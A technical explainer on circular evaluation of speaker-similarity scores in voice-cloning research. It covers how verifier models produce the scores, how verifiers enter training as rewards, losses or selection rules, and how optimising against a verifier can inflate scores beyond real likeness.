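# Circular evaluation of speaker similarity in generated speech

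## How a verification model scores the likeness of two voices

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech in the voice of a particular person. Researchers usually measure how close the clone is to the real voice with a speaker-verification model, or verifier, a neural network trained to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The verifier compares generated speech with a real recording of the target speaker and outputs a similarity score, and researchers report the average score over a test set. Developers also use verifiers to train or tune cloning systems. Circular evaluation means scoring a system with a verifier that was used to train or tune it.

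Suppose a team trains a cloning system by rewarding outputs that verifier A scores highly, then grades the system with verifier A and finds that the average score has risen from 0.76 to 0.80. The rise may come partly from a closer voice and partly from the system fitting quirks of verifier A that no listener would hear. The score alone can't show how much comes from each.

In *Seed-TTS* (2024), ByteDance's Seed team trained speech generators using the similarity score and word error rate (the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong) as rewards, then reported results on the same two measures. Similarity rose from 0.762 to 0.766 in English and from 0.796 to 0.801 in Mandarin. A listening comparison also favoured the rewarded version, but gains this small, measured by the model that supplied the reward, are weak evidence of a closer voice.

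Verifier A in the example is a training verifier, meaning its output shaped the system as a loss, a reward or a selection rule. A held-out verifier is one that was not used to build, tune or select the system.

### From a recording to a number

Most of the systems discussed here do zero-shot voice cloning, which means they copy a speaker who was absent from their training data, with no further training on that speaker. *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Zheng and Maleki, 2025) restricts the term to cloning from a single sample of the voice, sometimes with a transcript. VALL-E, introduced in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), needs a sample of only three seconds. This sample is the reference recording, which many papers call the prompt.

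A verifier turns a recording of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Developers train it on recordings labelled by speaker, so that embeddings of the same person are close together and those of different people are far apart. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One is a contrastive loss, which compares recordings within a training batch and penalises the network when a recording lies too near the wrong speaker. The other is classification, in which the network has to pick the right speaker from a fixed list, and developers then use one of its internal layers as the embedding.

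Classifiers of this kind often use a margin. The verifier in *Mega-TTS 2* (2023), for instance, comes from training with additive margin softmax, whose loss for one recording is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between the recording's embedding and a learned vector for speaker $j$, $y$ is the true speaker, $s$ is a scale factor and $m$ is the margin. Subtracting $m$ lowers the true speaker's score during training, so the loss becomes small only once the true speaker's cosine exceeds the others by more than the margin. This pulls each speaker's embeddings into a tighter cluster and widens the gaps between clusters.

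Neither kind of training requires the model to learn a graded scale of likeness. Both push apart the embeddings of two strangers who sound alike, and pull together those of one person recorded on a good day and a hoarse day. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper on evaluating text-to-speech, that this objective is poorly suited to measuring how similar two voices sound. Even so, earlier work that Carbonneau and colleagues cite found that distances between embeddings correlate with human judgments.

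The score itself is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If the reference recording has embedding $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and the generated speech has embedding $b = (2, 1, 2)$, the products of their matching entries sum to $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$. Each vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so SIM is $8/(3 \times 3) = 8/9$, or about 0.89. Multiplying $b$ by ten would not change SIM, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. A third recording with embedding $(2, -2, 1)$ would score $(2 - 4 + 2)/9 = 0$ against the reference.

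Real embeddings are longer (192 numbers for one common verifier, 512 for another), but the arithmetic is the same. SIM ranges from −1 to 1. Some papers call it SECS or SS, some multiply it by 100, and some report cosine distance, which is 1 − SIM, so it falls as the voices become more alike.

### The verifiers and the test set

A handful of verifiers account for most published scores:

- x-vector, an older network trained as a speaker classifier and still in wide use.
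- ECAPA-TDNN, a later refinement of the x-vector design that adds attention when it pools information over time.
- ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network of a type first developed for images, which treats the spectrogram much like a picture.
- ERes2Net, a convolutional network that combines features at several scales.
- TitaNet, NVIDIA's verifier, available through its NeMo toolkit.
- Resemblyzer, a Python package from the company Resemble AI, trained with a contrastive loss called GE2E.
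- WavLM-based models, which start from WavLM, a large network pre-trained on unlabelled speech, and fine-tune it for verification.

A results table that lists only "WavLM" doesn't identify which verification model produced the scores. *Mega-TTS 2* uses the smaller "base plus" version with an x-vector head, whereas *Seed-TTS* uses a fine-tuned WavLM-large, and the two models produce different embeddings.

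Many papers report SIM on the test set released with *Seed-TTS*, which draws about 1,000 English samples and 2,000 Mandarin samples from the public speech datasets Common Voice and DiDiSpeech, respectively. Each sample pairs a reference recording of 3 to 20 seconds with a second recording by the same person. The system under test is given the first recording and speaks the text of the second, so a researcher can score the clone and the real person on the same sentence. A further 400 "hard" sentences contain word repetitions and tongue twisters. *RSE-TTS* (2026) still uses the English part, which it counts as 1,088 utterances.

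### Why a raw score means little

A SIM of 0.63 can be good or poor depending on which verifier produced it. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) uses ECAPA-TDNN and reports 0.628 for its own system on the Seed-TTS test set, and 0.392 and 0.413 for two commercial systems from ElevenLabs. Most other papers use a WavLM-based verifier on this set, and nearly every recent system scores above 0.628 with it. Those scores can't be meaningfully compared with Voxtral's because the two verifiers spread voices differently over the range from −1 to 1.

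Several papers report scores from two verifiers. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) and *CosyVoice 3* (2025) give both WavLM-based and ERes2Net scores. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does the same and includes real speech. A few rows from its results show how much the scores depend on the choice of verifier.

| | Mandarin, WavLM | Mandarin, ERes2Net | English, WavLM | English, ERes2Net |
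|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| VoxCPM2 | 0.795 | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT-3.5B | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.762 | 0.815 |

LongCat-AudioDiT scores higher than Qwen-Audio under WavLM but lower under ERes2Net. In both languages, VoxCPM2 scores above real speech with one verifier and below it with the other. No fixed conversion between the two scales could produce that pattern, so the verifiers' scores must depend on partly different properties of the audio.

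Besides the verifier, a reader has to know whether the scored audio includes the prompt. In the continuation task, a system receives the first three seconds of a recording and generates the rest. One protocol scores only the audio after those three seconds, while another includes them, so that part of the scored audio is the speaker's own recording. For the same real speech, Yang and colleagues report a score of 0.754 without the prompt and 0.905 with it. The difference of 0.151 is far larger than the differences between leading systems in the table above.

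Papers also differ in the reference they score against. SIM-o compares generated speech with the original reference recording. SIM-r compares it with the same recording after the system's own audio codec has compressed and reconstructed it. Yang and colleagues warn that SIM-r is not comparable across systems with different codecs, because each system is then scored against a slightly different target. *RSE-TTS* cleans its references with a speech-enhancement model, trims silence and evens out loudness before scoring, and its appendix gives scores against the untouched references. These choices are all defensible, but two SIM values are comparable only if the verifier, the test set and the processing match.

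### Anchoring the scale with real speech

Scoring real recordings under the same settings gives the scale two reference points, the average score for pairs from the same speaker and the average for pairs from different speakers. Wang and colleagues scored same-speaker pairs from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and got 0.754. VALL-E reached 0.580 and an earlier system, YourTTS, 0.337, so both fall short of a true match. How far short depends on the different-speaker average. If that average were 0.10, a figure chosen only for illustration, VALL-E would have covered about three quarters of the distance from the different-speaker average to the same-speaker average, and YourTTS a little over a third. If it were 0.30, YourTTS would score only slightly above the average for different speakers.

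Anchors from one evaluation can't be reused in another either. In the table above, the same real Mandarin speech scores 0.755 with one verifier and 0.775 with the other, and real English speech scores lower than Mandarin with both. Anyone running an evaluation should therefore measure the anchors again, with the same verifier and recordings of similar length. Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025), in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, did this for each of four verifiers, and they caution that values from different verifiers cannot be compared. They also added a third anchor, the score against the most similar other speaker among their 24. This anchor is useful because a clone can easily score closer to its target than an average stranger does, but if it comes no closer than the nearest other person, it has not captured much of what makes the voice individual.

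Cloned speech can score above the same-speaker anchor. In the Seed-TTS results, real English speech scored 0.730 and the system's clones scored 0.762. The Seed team's explanation is that two recordings of one person can differ in speaking style and background, while the clone carries over those features from the reference recording. That seems plausible, and it means a clone can score higher than the real person without being more like them. The team also passed the real English speech through its vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform, and the score dropped to 0.702. This loss of 0.028 from resynthesis alone is seven times the English gain from the similarity reward.

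The equal error rate (EER) summarizes the two groups of scores in one number. A verifier accepts a pair as one speaker if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the verifier accept more pairs from different speakers (false acceptances), while raising it makes the verifier reject more pairs from the same speaker (false rejections). The EER is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal. Good verifiers have low EERs on real speech. The one in *Mega-TTS 2* has an EER of 0.84% on the standard trial list of VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews, and 1.758% on a harder list.

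In speech synthesis the EER has a second use, in which a higher value is better. The researcher measures how well a threshold separates genuine–genuine pairs from synthetic–genuine pairs. An EER near 0% means that the clones are easy to pick out, while 50%, the best result for a clone, means that the verifier does no better than chance.

Carbonneau and colleagues used this second form to test the measure itself, with seven verifiers and real recordings of 42 English speakers. When they split one person's recordings at random into two groups, the EER was about 50%, as it should be. When they put the short recordings in one group and the long ones in the other, it fell to between 30% and 39%, although the speaker was the same. Adding moderate white noise to one group lowered it to 38% for the most robust verifier and 15% for Resemblyzer. A simple filter that changed the balance of low and high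 frequencies lowered Resemblyzer's EER to 1%, and matching the frequency balance again returned it to 50%.

A clone's similarity score can therefore drop because its audio is shorter or noisier than the recordings it is compared with, even if the voice has not changed. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend three easy remedies: generate the same sentences as the real recordings so that durations match, check noise levels in both sets of audio, and equalise the frequency balance before scoring.

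### The score as a training signal

SIM is a number that a computer can produce for any piece of audio, which also makes it convenient to train on. In reinforcement learning, the system generates an output, a scoring rule assigns it a reward, and an update to the system's parameters makes high-reward outputs more likely. A popular variant is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the system samples a group of outputs, and the method judges each one against the rest of its group:

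$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If SIM were the only reward and four outputs scored 0.70, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.80, the mean would be 0.75, the standard deviation about 0.036, and the advantages roughly −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4.

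Xiang and colleagues apply GRPO to the part of their system that renders the sound. That part normally produces the same output from the same starting noise, so they add randomness during generation to get a varied group of outputs. Their reward combines speaker similarity with intelligibility and a predicted quality rating, so SIM is not the only thing training can improve.

Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, scores of 0.790, 0.794, 0.796 and 0.800 would yield exactly the same four advantages as the wider spread above. Training on SIM can therefore keep favouring differences of a few thousandths, which may be detectable only by the verifier.

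## Finding where the verifier entered the system

The first step in checking a similarity score is to list every use of a speaker-verification model in building or running the system. Only verifiers absent from this list count as held-out. Some uses can be hard to find, because a paper may describe one in its methods, another in its data preparation and a third in an appendix.

A verifier can enter by five routes. The table orders them from the weakest push on the score to the strongest.

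| Route | What the verifier supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An embedding of the reference recording | The generator's weights, through its ordinary training loss |
| Filtering data or choosing checkpoints | A decision to keep or drop | The training set, or the choice of finished model |
| Best-of-N selection | A score for each candidate | The choice of output, with the weights left alone |
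| Reward without gradients | One score for each generated clip | The generator's weights |
| Loss with gradients | A direction of change for every value in the output | The generator's weights |

This order is a rule of thumb. A team that keeps the best of 1,000 candidates may well raise SIM more than a team that adds a verifier loss with a tiny weight. But the routes carry very different amounts of information. *DMOSpeech* (Li, Kumar and Jin, 2024) represents each second of speech as 40 frames of 64 numbers, so ten seconds take 25,600 numbers. A reward gives training one number for that whole clip, while a loss with gradients gives it one for each of the 25,600 values, with a sign for the direction of change and a size for how strongly the score would respond.

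### Input, filtering and selection

Many cloning systems give the generator a speaker embedding, which a verifier computes from the reference recording, and train the generator to produce speech that fits both the embedding and the text. The training loss compares the output with real speech, and the verifier never processes the output, so training doesn't reward a high SIM. But if the embedding omits some feature of a voice, the generator can't get that feature from it, and a score from the same verifier won't reveal that the feature is missing.

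*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this route. A frozen verifier, CAM++, computes an embedding from a random ten-second crop of each training recording, and the component that renders the sound takes that embedding as one of its inputs. The system is later trained by reinforcement learning with a similarity reward, so a verifier enters it at least twice. Under the definitions used here, a verifier that supplies only an input is not a training verifier, because its output was not used as a loss, reward or selection rule. It is not held-out either, because it was used to build the system.

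A verifier can help filter the training data before the generator trains. *AuK Technical Report* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that removes noisy or inconsistent recordings and verifies speaker identity as one of its checks. *SwanVoice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses CAM++ embeddings to work out who is speaking in long recordings before cutting them into training examples. In both cases the signal is coarse, because the verifier only helps decide which recordings belong to one person. The generator then trains on the remaining recordings with its usual loss. Those recordings come from real people, which limits how far a filter can pull the generator towards sounds that only the verifier would score highly.

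A verifier can also choose between finished models. Suppose a team saves $K$ checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and keeps the one with the highest mean SIM over $n$ prompts:

$$k^* = \arg\max_{k} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{SIM}\big(a_j, b_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the embedding of reference recording $j$, and $b_j^{(k)}$ is the embedding of the speech that checkpoint $k$ generates for it. Choosing among ten checkpoints carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information from the verifier into the system.

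The rule covers settings as well as checkpoints. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of decoding audio on the English part of the Seed-TTS test set. SIM was 0.535 when the decoder also received the prompt and 0.495 when it did not. A team that adopts a setting because of such a comparison has used the verifier for selection, even though no weights changed. Inworld used listeners' votes rather than the verifier to guide its choice of checkpoint for the version of its model that follows style tags such as "whispering".

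Best-of-N selection applies the idea to each output separately. The system generates $N$ candidates for one prompt, and the verifier picks

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \mathrm{SIM}\big(S(y_{\mathrm{ref}}), S(y_i)\big)$$

where $S$ is the verifier, $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference recording and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the candidates. The gain depends on how much the candidates' scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of four lies on average $1.03\sigma$ above the mean, the best of eight $1.42\sigma$ and the best of sixteen $1.77\sigma$. With a $\sigma$ of 0.02, chosen only for illustration, keeping the best of eight would add about 0.028 to the reported SIM without any change to the model. A results table therefore needs to give $N$, and readers need to know whether the competing systems had the same number of attempts.

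### A reward without gradients

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's score to update the generator's weights, but it uses nothing else from the verifier. The scores show which of two clips rated higher, but not which part of the clip made the difference.

TTS-1 is a clear example. For each prompt, the model generates eight sequences of audio tokens, and a decoder turns them into waveforms. A version of WavLM-large fine-tuned for speaker verification then compares each waveform with the reference recording. The reward adds this comparison to the word error rate (WER) and to DNSMOS, a model's prediction of how listeners would rate the audio quality:

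$$R = \alpha\, e^{-2.5\,\mathrm{WER}} + \beta\, \frac{\mathrm{SIM}+1}{2} + \gamma\, \frac{\mathrm{DNSMOS}-1}{4}$$

Inworld set all three weights to 1 in its combined experiment. The middle term halves any change in SIM, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 0.05 to the reward. Cutting WER from 4% to 2% adds nearly as much, about 0.046. Inworld also trained three models on one reward each, and each model improved on the measure it was rewarded for.

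TTS-1 uses GRPO but computes the advantage as $A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)$, without dividing by the standard deviation. Inworld omitted the division because it can bias training according to how hard each prompt is. Omitting it also means that rewards that differ by a few thousandths produce only small advantages.

SwanVoice, a ByteDance system for long monologues and dialogues, gives equal weight to pronunciation and similarity:

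$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\mathrm{phone}} + r_{\mathrm{sim}}), \qquad r_{\mathrm{sim}} = \cos\big(S(y), S(y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Its update method, DiffusionNFT, converts each candidate's reward into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\operatorname{clip}(r_i - \bar r,\, -A_{\max},\, A_{\max})}{2A_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the candidates for one prompt, and $A_{\max}$ limits the influence of any single candidate. Training pulls the generator towards candidates with weights near 1 and away from those with weights near 0. Suppose four candidates pronounce the text equally well and have SIMs of 0.70, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.80. Their rewards differ from the mean by −0.025, −0.005, 0.005 and 0.025. If $A_{\max}$ is 0.05, their weights are 0.25, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.75.

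JoyAI-Voice 2.0 uses the same update method with the reward

$$R = \lambda_{\mathrm{asr}} R_{\mathrm{asr}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{ss}} R_{\mathrm{ss}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{asr}}$ rewards a low word error rate and $R_{\mathrm{ss}}$ rewards similarity, both after normalisation. For the first few hundred steps, Chen and colleagues weighted accuracy over similarity by 5 to 1. They then reversed the ratio, because the accuracy reward had begun to fluctuate and similarity still gave finer feedback. The later part of training therefore pursued mainly SIM, a fact that the phrase "combined reward" would hide. When listing a reward, it is worth recording its weight and whether the weight changed.

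A model can also inherit the effect of a reward from the model it was built from. Ma and colleagues trained AuK with a similarity reward of the same cosine form, then built a faster version, AuK-Flash, which started from AuK's weights and was trained to match AuK's behaviour in far fewer steps. This second stage used no verifier, but AuK-Flash still carries the effect of the reward, and its average SIM on the Seed-TTS test set is 0.790, against 0.795 for AuK. The list therefore has to cover the training of any earlier model that supplied starting weights or served as a teacher.

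### A loss that passes gradients through the verifier

The verifier enters the system most directly when it is part of the training calculation. An early example is the feedback constraint in *From Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Speech Synthesis, Deep Transfer with Feedback Constraint* (Cai, Zhang and Li, 2020). The constraint was a response to a weakness in a 2018 design that gave the generator a verifier's embedding as input. When the verifier processed the resulting speech, its embeddings of a person's synthetic speech and of the same person's real speech formed separate clusters.

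Their generator predicts a mel spectrogram, a map of sound energy over time and frequency, from text and a speaker embedding. During training, the verifier, a ResNet34 network trained on more than 7,000 speakers, computes a second embedding from the predicted spectrogram. A speaker-consistency loss then penalises the cosine distance between this embedding and that of the real speech:

$$L_{\mathrm{spk}} = 1 - \cos\big(S(x_{\mathrm{real}}), S(x_{\mathrm{gen}})\big)$$

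This term is added to the usual losses, such as the error between the predicted and real spectrograms. The verifier's weights stay frozen, and gradients pass through it to the generator.

Writing $a$ for the real embedding and $b$ for the generated one, the gradient of SIM with respect to $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{SIM}}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{\lVert b \rVert}\left(\frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert} - \mathrm{SIM}\,\frac{b}{\lVert b \rVert}\right)$$

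For the earlier example of $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and $b = (2, 1, 2)$, with a SIM of 8/9, the gradient with respect to $b$ is about $(-0.086, 0.123, 0.025)$. To raise SIM, training should lower the first entry of $b$, raise the second and slightly raise the third. Backpropagation then continues through the verifier's layers to find which changes to the spectrogram would shift the embedding that way, and through the generator to find which weight changes would produce them. The changes to the spectrogram may or may not be audible to a listener.

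The baseline already received its input embedding from the same verifier, so the experiment gives a rare direct comparison of two routes. The new system started as a partly trained baseline and continued training with the loss added, and both ended with the same number of training steps. For eight speakers whom Cai and colleagues had kept out of generator training, the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.333 to 0.577 when the input embedding came from a recording of a different sentence. For speakers from LibriSpeech, a separate dataset, it rose from 0.139 to 0.389.

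The equal error rate on the eight unseen speakers fell from 13.18% to 7.68%, compared with 1.76% for natural speech. Lower is better because the trials test whether the verifier can match speech to the right speaker. The paper describes only one verifier, which supplied the input, computed the loss and apparently also produced these scores.

Twelve listeners also compared the two systems, judging 38 pairs of clips on similarity and naturalness together. They favoured the system with the loss on all three test sets, so at least part of the improvement was audible. For speakers the generator had seen in training, however, they had no preference in more than half of the pairs, although the mean cosine similarity on that set rose from 0.394 to 0.670. Because each vote combined similarity with naturalness, the votes don't measure the gain in similarity alone. Cai and colleagues also suggested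 using the system for white-box spoofing, an attack on a verifier by someone who knows its internals. The loss is well suited to this because it trains the generator to score highly with one known verifier.

### A verifier distilled from other verifiers

DMOSpeech shows why the name of the training verifier may not settle the matter. Its original generator is a diffusion model, which produces speech by removing noise in 128 steps, too many to pass gradients through at reasonable cost. Li, Kumar and Jin trained a second generator to do the work in four steps. Gradients from a speaker-consistency loss could then reach every part of it, which had not been possible in YourTTS, an earlier system with a similar loss. The full training objective is

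$$L = L_{\mathrm{DMD}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}} L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{SV}} L_{\mathrm{SV}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{CTC}} L_{\mathrm{CTC}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{DMD}}$ keeps the new generator's output close to the original's, $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ comes from a network that learns to tell real speech from generated speech, and $L_{\mathrm{CTC}}$ penalises misread text. $L_{\mathrm{SV}}$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the output. Its weight is 0 for the first 10,000 of 40,000 training steps and 1 after that.

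The generator works on latents, a compressed form of audio, and public verifiers can't read these. Li, Kumar and Jin therefore built their own verifier for the loss. A reader who stopped at that point might take every public verifier to be held-out. According to the paper's appendix, though, they made the new one by distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of existing networks, its teachers. One teacher was a ResNet34 verifier from the WeSpeaker toolkit. The other was an ECAPA-TDNN verifier that takes its features from a fine-tuned WavLM-large. If $u$ and $v$ are the two teachers' embeddings of a recording and $e$ is the new verifier's, the distillation loss is

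$$L_{\mathrm{distil}} = 1 - \cos\big([u; v],\, e\big)$$

where $[u; v]$ is the two embeddings joined end to end.

A short calculation shows what this target implies. Let $u'$ and $v'$ be the teachers' embeddings of a second recording, and suppose that all four vectors have length 1. Then

$$\cos\big([u; v], [u'; v']\big) = \frac{u \cdot u' + v \cdot v'}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{\cos(u, u') + \cos(v, v')}{2}$$

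To the extent that the distillation succeeded, raising the new verifier's score means raising the average of the two teachers' scores. If the teachers' embeddings differ in length, the teacher with the longer embeddings gets more weight in that average.

DMOSpeech computes its reported SIM with a WavLM-large verifier from Microsoft's UniSpeech repository, and the paper links to the same repository for its WavLM teacher. It doesn't say whether the two are the same checkpoint. Either way, the evaluation is at least partly circular, because the loss pushed the generator towards high scores from the same verifier or a very similar one. Rescoring the output with the WeSpeaker ResNet34 would not fix this, since that model was the other teacher.

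The listening test shows that the speaker-consistency loss did improve voice similarity. Without this loss or the text loss, the four-step generator had a SIM of 0.53, and listeners rated its voice similarity at 3.69 out of 5. Adding the speaker-consistency loss raised SIM to 0.70 and the rating to 4.35. The circular score and the ratings moved in the same direction, but the ratings don't show how much of the 0.17 rise in SIM was audible. The loss also lowered naturalness from 4.19 to 4.07 and raised the word error rate from 5.67% to 6.62%, which is why Li, Kumar and Jin combined it with the text loss.

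### Recent systems with a speaker-similarity reward

Similarity rewards are common in recent speech systems. For example, *Multi-Reward GRPO for Stable and Prosodic Single-Codebook TTS LLMs at Scale* (Zhong, Yang and Wang, 2025) trains the speech model LLaSA with a reward that adds SIM to terms for intelligibility, length, stable token choice and natural pauses. The table gives five examples from 2025 and 2026.

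| System | Reward verifier | Verifier behind the reported score | Did listeners rate similarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTS-1 (2025) | WavLM-large, fine-tuned for verification | WavLM-large, fine-tuned for verification | No, only overall preference |
| LLaSA with GRPO, Zhong and colleagues (2025) | WavLM-large, fine-tuned for verification | Not stated | No, only naturalness |
| SwanVoice (2026) | From the UniSpeech repository, checkpoint not stated | UniSpeech-SAT, used to compare segments of the output | Not in the main text |
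| AuK (2026) | Off-the-shelf model, not named in the main text | Not named in the main text | Not in the main text |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 (2026) | Not stated | WavLM-based, exact model not stated | No |

Only TTS-1 identifies the kind of verifier used for both the reward and the reported score, and the two descriptions match. For LLaSA, AuK and JoyAI-Voice 2.0, it is unclear whether the reward and the score share a verifier. An overlap is likely for LLaSA because many papers score the Seed-TTS test set with a WavLM-based model. Until the developers state which verifiers they used, a reader can't count the scores as evidence from a held-out verifier.

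SwanVoice has a different problem. Its reported "timbre" score is the average similarity between segments of the generated speech, so it measures whether the voice stays the same throughout. A system that kept the same wrong voice for ten minutes would score well, so the score can't show how the reward affected likeness to the reference recording. SwanVoice scores 0.93 on monologues, and the ten competing systems score between 0.89 and 0.94.

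A shared verifier limits what a score can show, but it doesn't mean the score is inflated. Training on similarity doesn't guarantee a high SIM. JoyAI-Voice 2.0 was trained with similarity weighted 5 to 1 over accuracy in the late stages, yet its average SIM on the Seed-TTS test set is 0.748, well below the 0.792 of dots.tts, the highest in its comparison.

SIM can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the verifier's quirks. When Zhong and colleagues trained LLaSA with only the intelligibility and similarity rewards, its Mandarin SIM rose from 0.684 to 0.719. Adding rewards for length, stable token choice and pauses, none of which involve a verifier, raised it to 0.758, so more than half of the total gain came with those additions. The similarity reward stayed active in all of these runs, and the added rewards may have made it more effective. It is also possible that steadier speech,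 with fewer breakdowns, is closer to the speaker's voice.

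## Why the score can rise more than the likeness

Some clips score highly because the voice is close to the target's, and others because the verifier overestimates the similarity. Selecting or training on the score favours both kinds of clip, so the score tends to rise by more than the likeness does. A small model gives the size of the difference.

Write verifier A's score for a generated clip as

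$$s = q + e$$

where $q$ is the likeness that listeners would hear, expressed on the SIM scale, and $e$ is verifier A's own error. Suppose a system generates many candidates for one prompt. Across these candidates, $q$ has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and $e$ has standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Assume that both follow normal distributions and are independent, so that a candidate's true likeness gives no clue to whether verifier A overrates it. An error that is the same for every candidate can't change their ranking, so $e$ can have a mean of zero.

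### Splitting the gain from best-of-N selection

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. Let $c$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Keeping the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates then raises the score, on average, by

$$\Delta s = c\,\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

To find the likeness in this gain, take a candidate whose score lies $x$ above the mean. Its expected likeness lies above the mean by

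$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q, s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}\,x = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,x$$

The covariance is just $\sigma_q^2$, because $e$ is independent of $q$. Putting $\Delta s$ in place of $x$ gives the expected rise in likeness:

$$\Delta q = \frac{c\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

When $N = 8$, $c$ is about 1.42. With illustrative values of 0.03 for $\sigma_q$ and 0.04 for $\sigma_e$, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Selection then raises the score by $1.42 \times 0.05 = 0.071$ and the likeness by $1.42 \times 0.0009 / 0.05 = 0.026$, so 36% of the score gain is real and the rest is error. If listeners picked the closest of the eight voices themselves, likeness would rise by $1.42 \times 0.03 = 0.043$. Verifier A's choice achieves 60% of that increase, but the verifier's score rises nearly three times as much as the likeness listeners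 would hear.

The real share of the gain, $\sigma_q^2/(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2)$, equals the square of the correlation between score and likeness across the candidates. That correlation is 0.6 here. The share doesn't depend on $N$, but it does depend on how much the candidates differ in likeness. The next table shows this for eight candidates and the same verifier error of 0.04.

| Spread of likeness, $\sigma_q$ | Rise in score | Rise in likeness | Real share |
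|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 80% |
| 0.03 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.003 | 6% |

A weak system that captures a voice only some of the time would fall near the top row. A strong system whose candidates all sound about equally close to the voice would fall near the bottom, where the ranking is mostly error. The same verifier can therefore be useful early in a system's development and nearly useless later, even though the reported gain shrinks only by about half.

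Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same split for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two texts people would prefer. They note that, under the formula, if this kind of error were the only problem, the true quality would always rise with the score, only more slowly.

### When optimisation repeats or follows gradients

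Best-of-N selection can only choose among clips that the generator already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes the generator, so each round starts where the previous one ended. As a rough model, suppose that each round raises the generator's average output to the level of the previous round's best of eight, and that the spreads stay at 0.03 and 0.04. Three rounds then use 24 candidates per prompt and raise the score by 0.213. A single selection from the original generator would need roughly 60,000 candidates for the same gain.

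The model's assumptions may not hold for outputs this unusual. The value of $\sigma_e$ describes verifier A's errors on the generator's ordinary output, and verifier A was trained on real speech. Its errors may be much larger on outputs that differ greatly from both, and may no longer be independent of likeness. In that case, the 36% share does not apply, and likeness could even fall while the score rises.

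Gao and colleagues observed such a fall in language models. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ selection, the large model's score followed the curve

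$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the output from the generator's usual range. The true gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has vanished by $d = \alpha/\beta$. Going from 8 candidates to 1,000 raises $d$ only from about 1.1 to 2.4, so best-of-$n$ selection stays fairly close to ordinary output. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, which means that they withstood more optimisation. The fitted constants apply to text, and nothing guarantees that speaker verifiers follow the same curve.

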